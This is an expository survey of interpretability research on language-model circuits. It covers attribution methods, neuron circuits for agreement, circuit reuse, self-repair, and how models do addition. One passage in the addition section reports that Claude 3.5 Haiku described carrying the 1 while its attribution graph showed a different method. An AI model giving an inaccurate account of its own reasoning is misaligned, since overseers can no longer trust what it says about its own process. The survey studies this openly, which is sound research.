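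The curve depends on how well the parts are ranked. If irrelevant parts rank near the top, the circuit has to be large before it includes the ones that matter. Ablating each neuron separately would measure its influence directly, but in Llama 3.1 8B that means about 459,000 runs for one position in one prompt. This method would also miss neurons that matter only in combination.

Researchers therefore use gradients. One backward pass through the model gives the rate at which m changes with each activation. Let v(x) be a neuron's activation on "The parents" and v(x′) its activation on the paired prompt, "The parent". The simplest score multiplies the difference between these two activations by the gradient.

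This fails when the model's response levels off. Suppose that m rises by 1 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other, the gradient at 2 is zero, so the neuron gets a score of zero even though it accounts for the whole change. Integrated gradients (IG) corrects this by averaging the gradient along the way:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average of ∂m/∂v between v(x′) and v(x)

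In the example, the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a few points, and the estimate can be noisy in deep models.

Arora and colleagues replaced IG with relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed at the same time. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of IG needed ten. It treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants when computing the gradient, much as attribution graphs do.

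The remaining nonlinear step is in each Llama neuron, which multiplies two numbers that both depend on the same input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but the gradient attributes 6 to the input through the first number and another 6 through the second. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at each such multiplication. Otherwise, a path through three MLP blocks would be counted eight times. The simplified gradients serve only to rank the neurons, and the ablation tests use the original model.

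### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The four agreement tasks use different sentence structures. In the first, the verb directly follows a simple subject ("The parents"). In the second, the model must supply the verb inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), and in the third, the verb after such a clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). In the fourth, another noun comes between the subject and the verb ("The secretaries near the cars"). For each task, Arora and colleagues ranked the parts of Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

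The choice of unit had the largest effect on circuit size. An MLP block in this model has 14,336 neurons. It multiplies their activations by a matrix to get the 4,096 outputs that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated those outputs as the "neurons". When Arora and colleagues used the 14,336 activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller for the same quality, even though there were more units to choose from.

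A single active neuron changes almost every entry of the output vector, so a circuit needs thousands of output nodes to keep an effect that one activation node can capture. The researchers suggest that activations are the natural unit because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which favours separate roles for individual neurons, while nothing similar applies to the entries of the output. The scores fit this explanation, since those for activations were more extreme and came from layers throughout the model, whereas the highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

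With IG, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP eliminated this difference and produced the circuits of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which were nearly perfect on both scores. A neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Features had an advantage in this comparison, because a feature circuit could include an autoencoder's whole reconstruction error as a single node.

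Gemma 2 2B showed the same hundredfold difference in circuit size between activations and outputs, and the results for Gemma 2 9B were similar. In the 2B model, an autoencoder with four times as many features gave circuits of about the same size. So the belief that neurons are too entangled for small circuits came partly from measuring the wrong set of numbers. Circuit size can change by a factor of 100 in the same model, depending on which numbers are measured.

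The connections between the neurons are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and removed edges instead of nodes. They needed about 100,000 edges to bring faithfulness above 80 percent, or roughly 100 for each neuron they started with. A few hundred neurons may be enough to represent the distinction between singular and plural, but a diagram of how they influence each other would have too many edges to read.

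There is also no obvious place to stop adding neurons. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the top neuron at the last noun, just before the verb, has an IG score of 0.52, the tenth 0.20 and the twentieth 0.10. The neurons at the subject and at the preposition after it mostly sit in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is plural, while those at the last noun sit in late layers and respond to the form of the verb. This matches the order of steps that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B.

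### The Dallas question in neurons

Agreement needs only one piece of information, so Arora and colleagues also wrote 50 two-step questions, like the one about Dallas, for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. This time, without a paired prompt, they measured each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that supplied at least 0.5 percent of that sum.

This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the ones that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoder features. This agreement between two models, studied with different kinds of unit, makes it less likely that the intermediate step through Texas is an artifact of the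 transcoders.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, mostly in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, the model answered with the capitals of other states. In a gentler test, they scaled one "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal value. On most of the 50 questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

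These tests show that the chosen neurons influence the answer. They don't show that 23 neurons could produce it, and the selection favoured neurons that were easy to describe. The other 234 also passed the threshold. Even among the 23, the labels are loose: one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron to words ending in "un". (Surveys of single neurons show how common such mixtures are.)

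### Whether better searches find smaller circuits

If 200 neurons were needed only because the ranking was poor, a better ranking should give a smaller circuit. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking directly. Every part starts with a score of zero. Each training step draws a random circuit size k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring parts, and gives the others the values they had on the paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores to favour the correct answer. This gives a single ranking for all sizes, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

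That nesting seems to be only a mild restriction, even though the best 100 parts need not all be among the best 1,000. When the researchers used two older methods to train a separate selection of whole heads and MLP blocks for each size, 90 and 97 percent of the parts in a smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones.

They judged the rankings by two measures. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which would be about 1 if every circuit behaved exactly like the full model. The other, compactness, averages how often the circuit prefers the correct answer, with circuit size on a logarithmic scale. If the circuit went from always wrong to always right at one particular size, a compactness of 0.7 would put that size 30 percent of the way along the scale. For MLP neurons on the four agreement tasks, the results were:

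| Ranking | Compactness | Area under the faithfulness curve |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.66–0.69 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Trained, all sizes equally likely | 0.60–0.65 | 5.1–7.7 |
| Trained, small sizes more likely | 0.68–0.70 | 3.8–5.7 |

The trained ranking gives circuits that are at best only slightly smaller than those from integrated gradients. So a much more direct search didn't find a far smaller circuit for agreement, which is some evidence that the earlier sizes weren't just the result of poor selection.

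The areas are harder to reconcile with the idea that a circuit reproduces the model. A value of 7 means that partial circuits prefer the correct verb far more strongly than the whole model does, so a high score on this measure is a sign that the circuit exaggerates the behaviour. Partial circuits can do this by leaving out neurons that reduce the preference for the correct verb, which are also part of the model's computation.

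Which attribution method works best also depends on the choice of unit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues used whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes across twelve combinations of task and model, and found an average area of 0.72 for RelP and 1.30 for ten-step integrated gradients. The method that produced the smallest circuits of neurons was clearly worse at ranking these larger parts.

The model needs a larger share of its neurons to get arithmetic right than to get agreement right. On four kinds of arithmetic, including sums and questions about months and weekdays, compactness for neurons was between 0.49 and 0.59 with either integrated gradients or the trained ranking that favoured small sizes.

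In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without interventions. It records the model's activity on many prompts and fits a linear regression that predicts each part's activity from that of earlier parts, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. They tested it on 16 small transformers with known circuits of two to eight edges.

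CircuitLasso found 40 percent of the true edges on average. An edge-based version of integrated gradients found 49 percent, and a simpler gradient method found 30 percent. For all three, most of the errors were missed edges rather than false ones. These networks are tiny, and the result may not carry over to large models, but it suggests that a circuit can look small because the search missed part of it.

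The same researchers also looked for features that predict a person's profession from a biography. They selected 41 features in Pythia-70M, 55 in Gemma 2 2B and 59 in Gemma 2 9B. The method of Marks and colleagues selected 49, 65 and 71 in the same models. With both methods, the number of features grows by less than half as the models get more than a hundred times larger. The features all come from one layer and feed a separate classifier that the researchers trained, so the counts measure how compactly the model stores information about profession, not how much computation it uses to obtain it.

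Yin and colleagues have weaker evidence from GPT-2 small for their conclusion that a few features and edges govern predictions of whether a sentence is grammatical. The largest weights stand out, but 14 percent of the 32,768 features, or about 4,600, had weights above 0.41. The classifier was right on 72.8 percent of new sentences, compared with 69.1 percent when the penalty removed nearly all the weights. Because the classifier barely works, a small circuit for its predictions is little evidence of how the model judges grammar.

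### What a comparison of two verbs leaves out

The agreement result supports only the conclusion that, in these sentences, a few hundred neurons carry the difference between singular and plural to the output. To conclude that the computation is simple, one has to assume that this difference is most of what the model computes.

Pairing the prompts removes the computation they share. Before choosing between "are" and "is", the model has to identify the text as English and "parents" as a noun, and detect that a verb could come next. A neuron that does this work equally on "The parents" and "The parent" has the same activation on both, so v(x) − v(x′) is zero, and its score under IG or RelP is also zero.

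The measurement also doesn't test whether the circuit ranks "are" above words other than "is". Suppose the full model gives "are" a logit of 15, "who" 12 and "is" 11, and the circuit gives them 9, 12 and 5. The difference between "are" and "is" is 4 in both cases, so the circuit has a faithfulness of 1, even though its most likely next word is "who" instead of "are".

Averaging makes such a failure less likely, but it also makes the circuit look more self-sufficient than it is. Each ablated neuron is replaced by its average over the task's own sentences, which all follow one template. If every sentence has a noun in second place, the mean activity at that position still indicates a noun. The 200 neurons then have to supply only what varies between sentences, while the hundreds of thousands of "removed" neurons still supply the rest. The formula also subtracts m(∅), so any preference the averages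 produce by themselves does not count for or against the circuit.

The researchers ran two checks. In the first, they ranked the neurons without the paired prompts, by comparing each activation with zero. In the second, they also ablated to zero instead of to the mean. In both checks, MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than IG. This is good evidence about which unit and method to use, but it doesn't settle how large a circuit for the whole prediction would be, because both checks still measured the preference for one verb over the other.

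Leaving all the attention heads running in the original experiment seems to have made little difference to the compactness scores. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues repeated the agreement tasks with both heads and neurons open to ablation, the best scores went from 0.68–0.70 to 0.67–0.69. Few heads seem to carry the difference between the two prompts. However, an ablated head still received its values from the paired prompt, so it kept doing whatever both sentences require.

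The templates also limit the result, because the 40 test pairs have the same structure as the 300 training pairs. The test pairs show that a circuit works for new nouns and verbs, but they don't test it on new kinds of sentence. Different experiments are needed to find out whether the same neurons recur elsewhere and whether other parts of the model take over when those neurons are removed.

The capital-city task shows some of the computation that different prompts share, because it had no paired prompt to cancel that computation out. Arora and colleagues found twelve neurons that appeared in the circuits for every set of questions they studied, at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons carried no information specific to the task. That is sensible for explaining why the answer is "Austin", but the removed neurons had passed the same test of influence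 on the output as the others.

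## Whether circuits recur across prompts and what happens when parts are removed

Arora and colleagues chose their roughly 200 agreement neurons from a ranking averaged over hundreds of sentence pairs. Each sentence might also rely on many neurons that few other sentences use, in which case the shared circuit would leave out much of the computation on any one prompt.

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits recur across prompts by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task studied in GPT-2, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They did this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In each model they looked for circuits made of attention heads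 and whole MLP blocks, and separately for circuits made of individual neurons.

### Measuring reuse and specificity

A prompt's circuit was the top-scoring 10% of nodes, and a task's circuit was every node that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Reuse was the average share of a prompt's circuit that was also in the task's circuit. For example, if 21 of the 24 nodes in a prompt's circuit are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 88%.

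Li and Subramani then ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they compared the result with a random set of the same size and composition:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

They also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without another task's circuit. If addition loses 60 points without the addition circuit and an average of 59 without another task's circuit, the gap is one point, and the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

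The first number in each cell below comes from ranking the nodes with integrated gradients, and the second from RelP.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, in points) | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Researchers therefore have to choose between circuits that recur across prompts and circuits that are specific to a task. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks vary little across either prompts or tasks, while circuits of neurons are specific to their task but share few neurons from one prompt to the next.

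The high reuse of the coarse circuits is partly trivial. In Gemma 2 2B, a 10% circuit can hold 24 nodes, and integrated gradients fills nearly all of it with the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any prompt from any task therefore gives almost the same circuit, which shows only that the model needs its MLP blocks. Addition is a partial exception to the circuits' lack of task specificity. Ablating the nodes that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

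A common mechanism may exist even where neuron reuse is low. Ten percent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, over a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement in a larger model. Most of those 24,000 probably matter little, so it isn't surprising that they vary. With integrated gradients, about 2,200 neurons recurred for the average task, less than 1% of the total, yet on most tasks ablating them did far more damage than ablating random neurons. Circuit size doesn't fully explain the low reuse, though, because reuse was still much lower for neurons than for coarse nodes when Li and Subramani shrank the circuits to the top 1%.

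Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons hardly changed the result in Gemma 2 2B, although features are meant to be better units. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were nearly identical. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits. A dictionary with four times as many features didn't increase reuse on any of the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

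The features that recur across prompts aren't always important to the model's answer. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred across prompts in the indirect-object task, the model still got every answer right. When they instead ablated each prompt's own top features, the correct name became far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

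Reuse also changes during training. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training checkpoints, Li and Subramani counted a head or MLP block as reused only if it appeared in at least 95% of a task's prompt circuits. Reuse was 44 to 67% within the first 32 billion tokens of training, and between 0 and 26% for most of the rest of the main training run. Accuracy on most of the tasks was near chance for most of that run, so the early circuits recurred in a model that couldn't yet do the tasks. The drop in reuse therefore doesn't show that the computation becomes more varied as the model learns.

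### Two ranking methods, two different circuits

Integrated gradients and RelP often disagree about which nodes belong to a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit's contents therefore depended more on the method than on the task. For neurons, the overlap between methods was only 0.16.

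Some of this comes from integrated gradients' bias toward MLP blocks. RelP also did poorly on coarse nodes, where ablating its circuits did only slightly more damage than ablating random ones. But the methods may also measure different things. Li and Subramani set up RelP to estimate the effect of restoring a node's normal activation while the model processes the contrasting prompt. Restoring a node can have a large effect even if removing it has almost none, particularly when another part of the model can do the same job.

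### Other parts can take over

Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across such substitutes in 2022 while studying the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. After they ablated the three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads did more of the copying. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part.

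In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. For 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of each layer's importance. One was the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. The other was how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, though it should have been at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

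The model was compensating for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. In one example, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the predicted word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training might occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that still work when this happens, but they called this conjecture.

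*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports ablating single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. Self-repair is the head's direct effect on the correct word's logit minus the amount the logit falls when the head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model hardly compensated, and on others the correct word's logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

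Part of the repair came from arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the divisor changes from S to S′, and d is the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δd

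Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Because the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, more than half of the head's contribution seems to have come back, although no other part has done anything differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute some of the rest to small groups of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt.

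### Why removing one part at a time can miss both

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe the problem. Suppose two parts, A1 and A2, feed a third part, which adds 1 to the correct logit. If the third part is an OR gate, either input alone produces the full effect. If it is an AND gate, it needs both inputs. If it is what the paper calls an ADDER, each input supplies half of the effect.

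| Gate | Loss when A1 alone is removed | Loss when both are removed | Gain when A1 alone is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the OR gate, removing either A1 or A2 alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. A method that scores each part by removing it alone gives both a zero and leaves out the whole mechanism. A method that removes parts one after another without putting them back does slightly better. It discards A1 and keeps A2, which is now essential. If it had started with A2, it would have kept A1, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of the search.

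Restoring parts one at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate but misses both inputs of an AND gate, so Chen and colleagues test both restoring and removing parts. They class a connection as OR if only restoring reveals it, AND if only removing does, and ADDER if both do.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based on only those three measurements in the intact model can tell them apart. The researchers instead measure how much more a part matters after removing a set of primary parts.

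In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowers the preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest. Gong and colleagues ranked all the other heads by how much more they mattered once the name movers were gone. A backup head ranked above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% when heads were ranked by the best score from the intact model. However, this method requires knowing the primary parts in advance, and they are unknown in most circuits.

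Real heads also behave less predictably than logic gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied four of the eight backup heads that behave most like name movers. Three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they don't substitute for them. A different backup head did, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Another switched from favouring the wrong name to favouring the right one.

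Replacing the activations of all 144 heads with those from a contrasting prompt did less damage than replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit (3.68 against 4.75). The other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit's activations are replaced.

For subject-verb agreement, however, these interactions seem to matter little. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* ranked heads by the effect of removing them and by the effect of restoring them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.996 for agreement, but for the indirect-object task it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The agreement result supports the small circuits found for that task, but it partly reflects the choice of prompts. Changing one noun from singular to plural alters the activations only slightly, and the researchers prove that interactions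 shrink as that difference shrinks. When they only swapped the two names in the indirect-object task, its correlation rose to 0.92. A backup for agreement could therefore exist without showing up when the prompts are this similar.

### Searching for sets instead of single parts

Testing every combination of parts would reveal all the interactions, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed a search that requires less computation in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026).

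In an example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so a simple test that only removes her throw would find that it made no difference. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and then remove Suzy's throw. In a model, this means keeping some later parts at their original activations so that they can't compensate for the removed part. On the indirect-object task, the backup heads as a group scored 0.74 on the simple test and the name movers only 0.14. With later parts held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

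The JuntaLearner algorithm draws random sets of attention heads and replaces their activations with those from a contrasting prompt. Heads in the sets whose replacement did the most damage become more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large and shrink during training, so the algorithm can find groups of heads that matter together before it separates their members.

The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks, including agreement, in three models. With one setting per model, it barely improved on exact tests of one head at a time. Its average score for how much damage removing the circuits did was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the exact tests. A score of 1 would mean that removing even very small circuits did as much damage as removing every head. Choosing the best setting for each task raised JuntaLearner's score to 0.67, but the researchers made that choice using the same scores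 they report in the comparison. Holding later parts fixed, the idea behind the bottle example, made the results worse in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest gain was speed on the Llama model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and the exact tests took 97 minutes.

So the interactions that are prominent in the indirect-object circuit may make little difference to most rankings of heads, or the new method may capture them poorly. But the method does better than training on single heads, which is some evidence that sets of heads matter.

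*Slaying the Hydra* also offers a partial solution to Li and Subramani's dilemma. Its circuits contained only attention heads, and removing them damaged the intended task much more than other tasks. Subtracting the average damage to other tasks lowered the score only from 0.65 to 0.48. Coarse circuits may therefore lack specificity mainly because they include whole MLP blocks. The comparison isn't exact, since the tasks differ and replacing activations with those from a contrasting prompt disrupts the model less than setting them to zero.

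### Grouping neurons by role

Li and Subramani count a neuron as recurring only if that same neuron appears in the circuits for different prompts. If several neurons have the same function and the model uses different ones for different prompts, measured reuse is low even though the mechanism is the same. Grouping the neurons by function would then make the circuit recur without making it less specific.

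There is some evidence that parts of a circuit that can stand in for one another have the same function. Chen and colleagues labelled the heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit by function and found that the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different ones. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for the word after "an" seem to resemble the inputs to an OR gate, since the model can do without any one of them.

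But parts that behave similarly aren't necessarily interchangeable. For example, three backup heads never take over from the name movers. Sparse autoencoders already group neuron activity into features, but this made circuits recur much more often only for addition. Researchers could also make any circuit recur by defining roles broadly enough, since every prompt has some neurons that "promote the right answer". To test a grouping properly, they would have to fix the roles on one set of prompts, then predict which neurons fill them on new prompts and what happens when those neurons are ablated. Li and Subramani's experiments don't include such a test.

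### Whether ablation creates the backup

A model never loses an attention head in normal use, so self-repair could be an artifact of removing one. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found is such an artifact, because no other component takes over from the missing head. Results also depend on the ablation method. Zeroing the output of one head they examined sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been helping to raise it.

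Other cases of apparent repair come from layers routinely correcting the layers before them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in models with nothing ablated. In five of seven open model families, a layer's output partly reverses the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern develops during training, and the correction grows with the earlier layer's output.

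This can look like self-repair. Suppose one layer adds 1 to a logit and the next subtracts 0.3 in response. Ablating the first layer removes its contribution of 1, but the second layer then stops subtracting 0.3, so the logit falls by only 0.7. An experimenter would record 30% self-repair even though the model has no backup. The late MLP blocks in McGrath and colleagues' experiments responded similarly.

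The backup heads in GPT-2 need a different explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction between layers in that model. Gong and colleagues also have evidence that these heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. When they removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage, their method ranked backups above other heads only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. When they removed the name movers and held the outputs of the heads their method had picked out at their normal values, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

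An explanation of why GPT-2 normally writes "Mary" can leave out a backup head, which does nothing until another head is missing, but an explanation meant to predict the effects of editing the model or switching off part of it has to include that head, which makes it longer.

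## Case studies of addition and character counting

On addition problems, circuits of features recurred much more often than circuits of neurons. Researchers can also test every problem that adds two numbers between 0 and 99, since there are only 10,000. They can check what a part of the model does on all of them instead of guessing from examples, which lets them compare rival descriptions of the same computation.

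Ameisen and colleagues used "operand plots" to show which addition problems activate a feature. Each plot is a 100-by-100 grid, and each square shows how active the feature is on the "=" sign of one problem. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

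The attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku has several paths that run in parallel and combine at the end. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add the ones digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

One path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer, going from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. Together, the three paths promote features for sums ending in 95, and then the answer.

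The estimate can be rough, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. The model also doesn't need to carry the 1, since an estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but not the last digit. These results support the separation of the two paths better than they support any account of what the model does when one path fails.

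Haiku's description of its method doesn't match the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, but the graph for the answer 95 contained the same kinds of features as before.

The lookup feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the year ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6. This part of the explanation covers a wide range of prompts, but it doesn't show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

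The three paths are a summary of many parts. In 18L, the smaller research model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition. Almost none of them represent the complete answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the model's method as several partial rules rather than one coherent procedure.

### Why the lookup step is necessary

A feature that detects "the sum is 5" would seem simpler than a set of lookup features, but a transcoder feature can't compute this directly from the two numbers. Suppose that each number contributes separately to the feature's input:

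p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

The feature is active when p exceeds a threshold. Now compare four problems:

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

The two sides are equal because both contain u(1), u(2), v(3), v(4) and two copies of c. If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. So a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint because the four problems form a parallelogram on an operand plot.

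A lookup feature avoids the problem by detecting a single combination. If a number ending in 6 contributes 1, a number ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present. A later feature can add up the lookup features for all the combinations whose sums end in 5. The computation needs at least one intermediate step, so this part of the graph's complexity comes from the task and the kind of unit, not from careless training.

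The constraint depends on the unit, however. Ameisen and colleagues attribute it to the fact that both the model's neurons and the transcoder's features apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. Neurons in Llama models multiply two such sums. In simplified form, with s = a + b − 5, a neuron could compute

max(0, 1 + s) × (1 − s)

For whole numbers, this is positive only when a + b = 5, so a single neuron could detect the sum in one step. A transcoder trained to imitate that neuron would still need several lookup features. A graph of such a model could therefore show several lookup features where the model has one neuron.

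### A bag of rules

Researchers who study neurons instead of transcoder features have described addition similarly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) add, subtract, multiply and divide. In Llama 3 8B, they first found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks, with an average faithfulness of 0.96. They then found that about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough in each of the middle and late layers, where the answer appears.

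Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation, across 16 layers. They plotted when each neuron was active and compared the plots with a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. On the problem 226 − 68, many of these rule-matching neurons each slightly raise the logit of 158, and together they produce the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of partial rules with no particular order.

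Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which that rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still got most of the affected problems right, because several unrelated rules apply to each one. Some neurons also fail to respond to problems that fit their rule.

There is only modest evidence that such gaps may explain the model's mistakes. In a sample of 50 problems Llama 3 8B got right and 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, and those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower. The researchers also wrote the list of rules themselves, and counted a match when the overlap between a rule and a neuron's strongest activations exceeded 0.6. The 91% figure therefore shows that the neurons have recognisable patterns, but not that these rules are the best way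 to divide up the computation.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers and arrived at a much more orderly account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 addition problems correctly. In all three, they found that the activations for a number a roughly follow a formula with nine terms. One is a itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T:

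cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T places the numbers around a circle, so numbers that differ by T share a point. The circle with period 10 therefore represents a number's last digit, and the circle with period 2 represents whether it is odd or even. Combining a circle with the straight line given by *a* produces a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a problem and then restored its original activations at one layer. Restoring the real activations raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Restoring only what the helix formula captures raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. For comparison, they also kept only the nine directions along which the activations vary most, without assuming a shape.

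| Problem | Real activations | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
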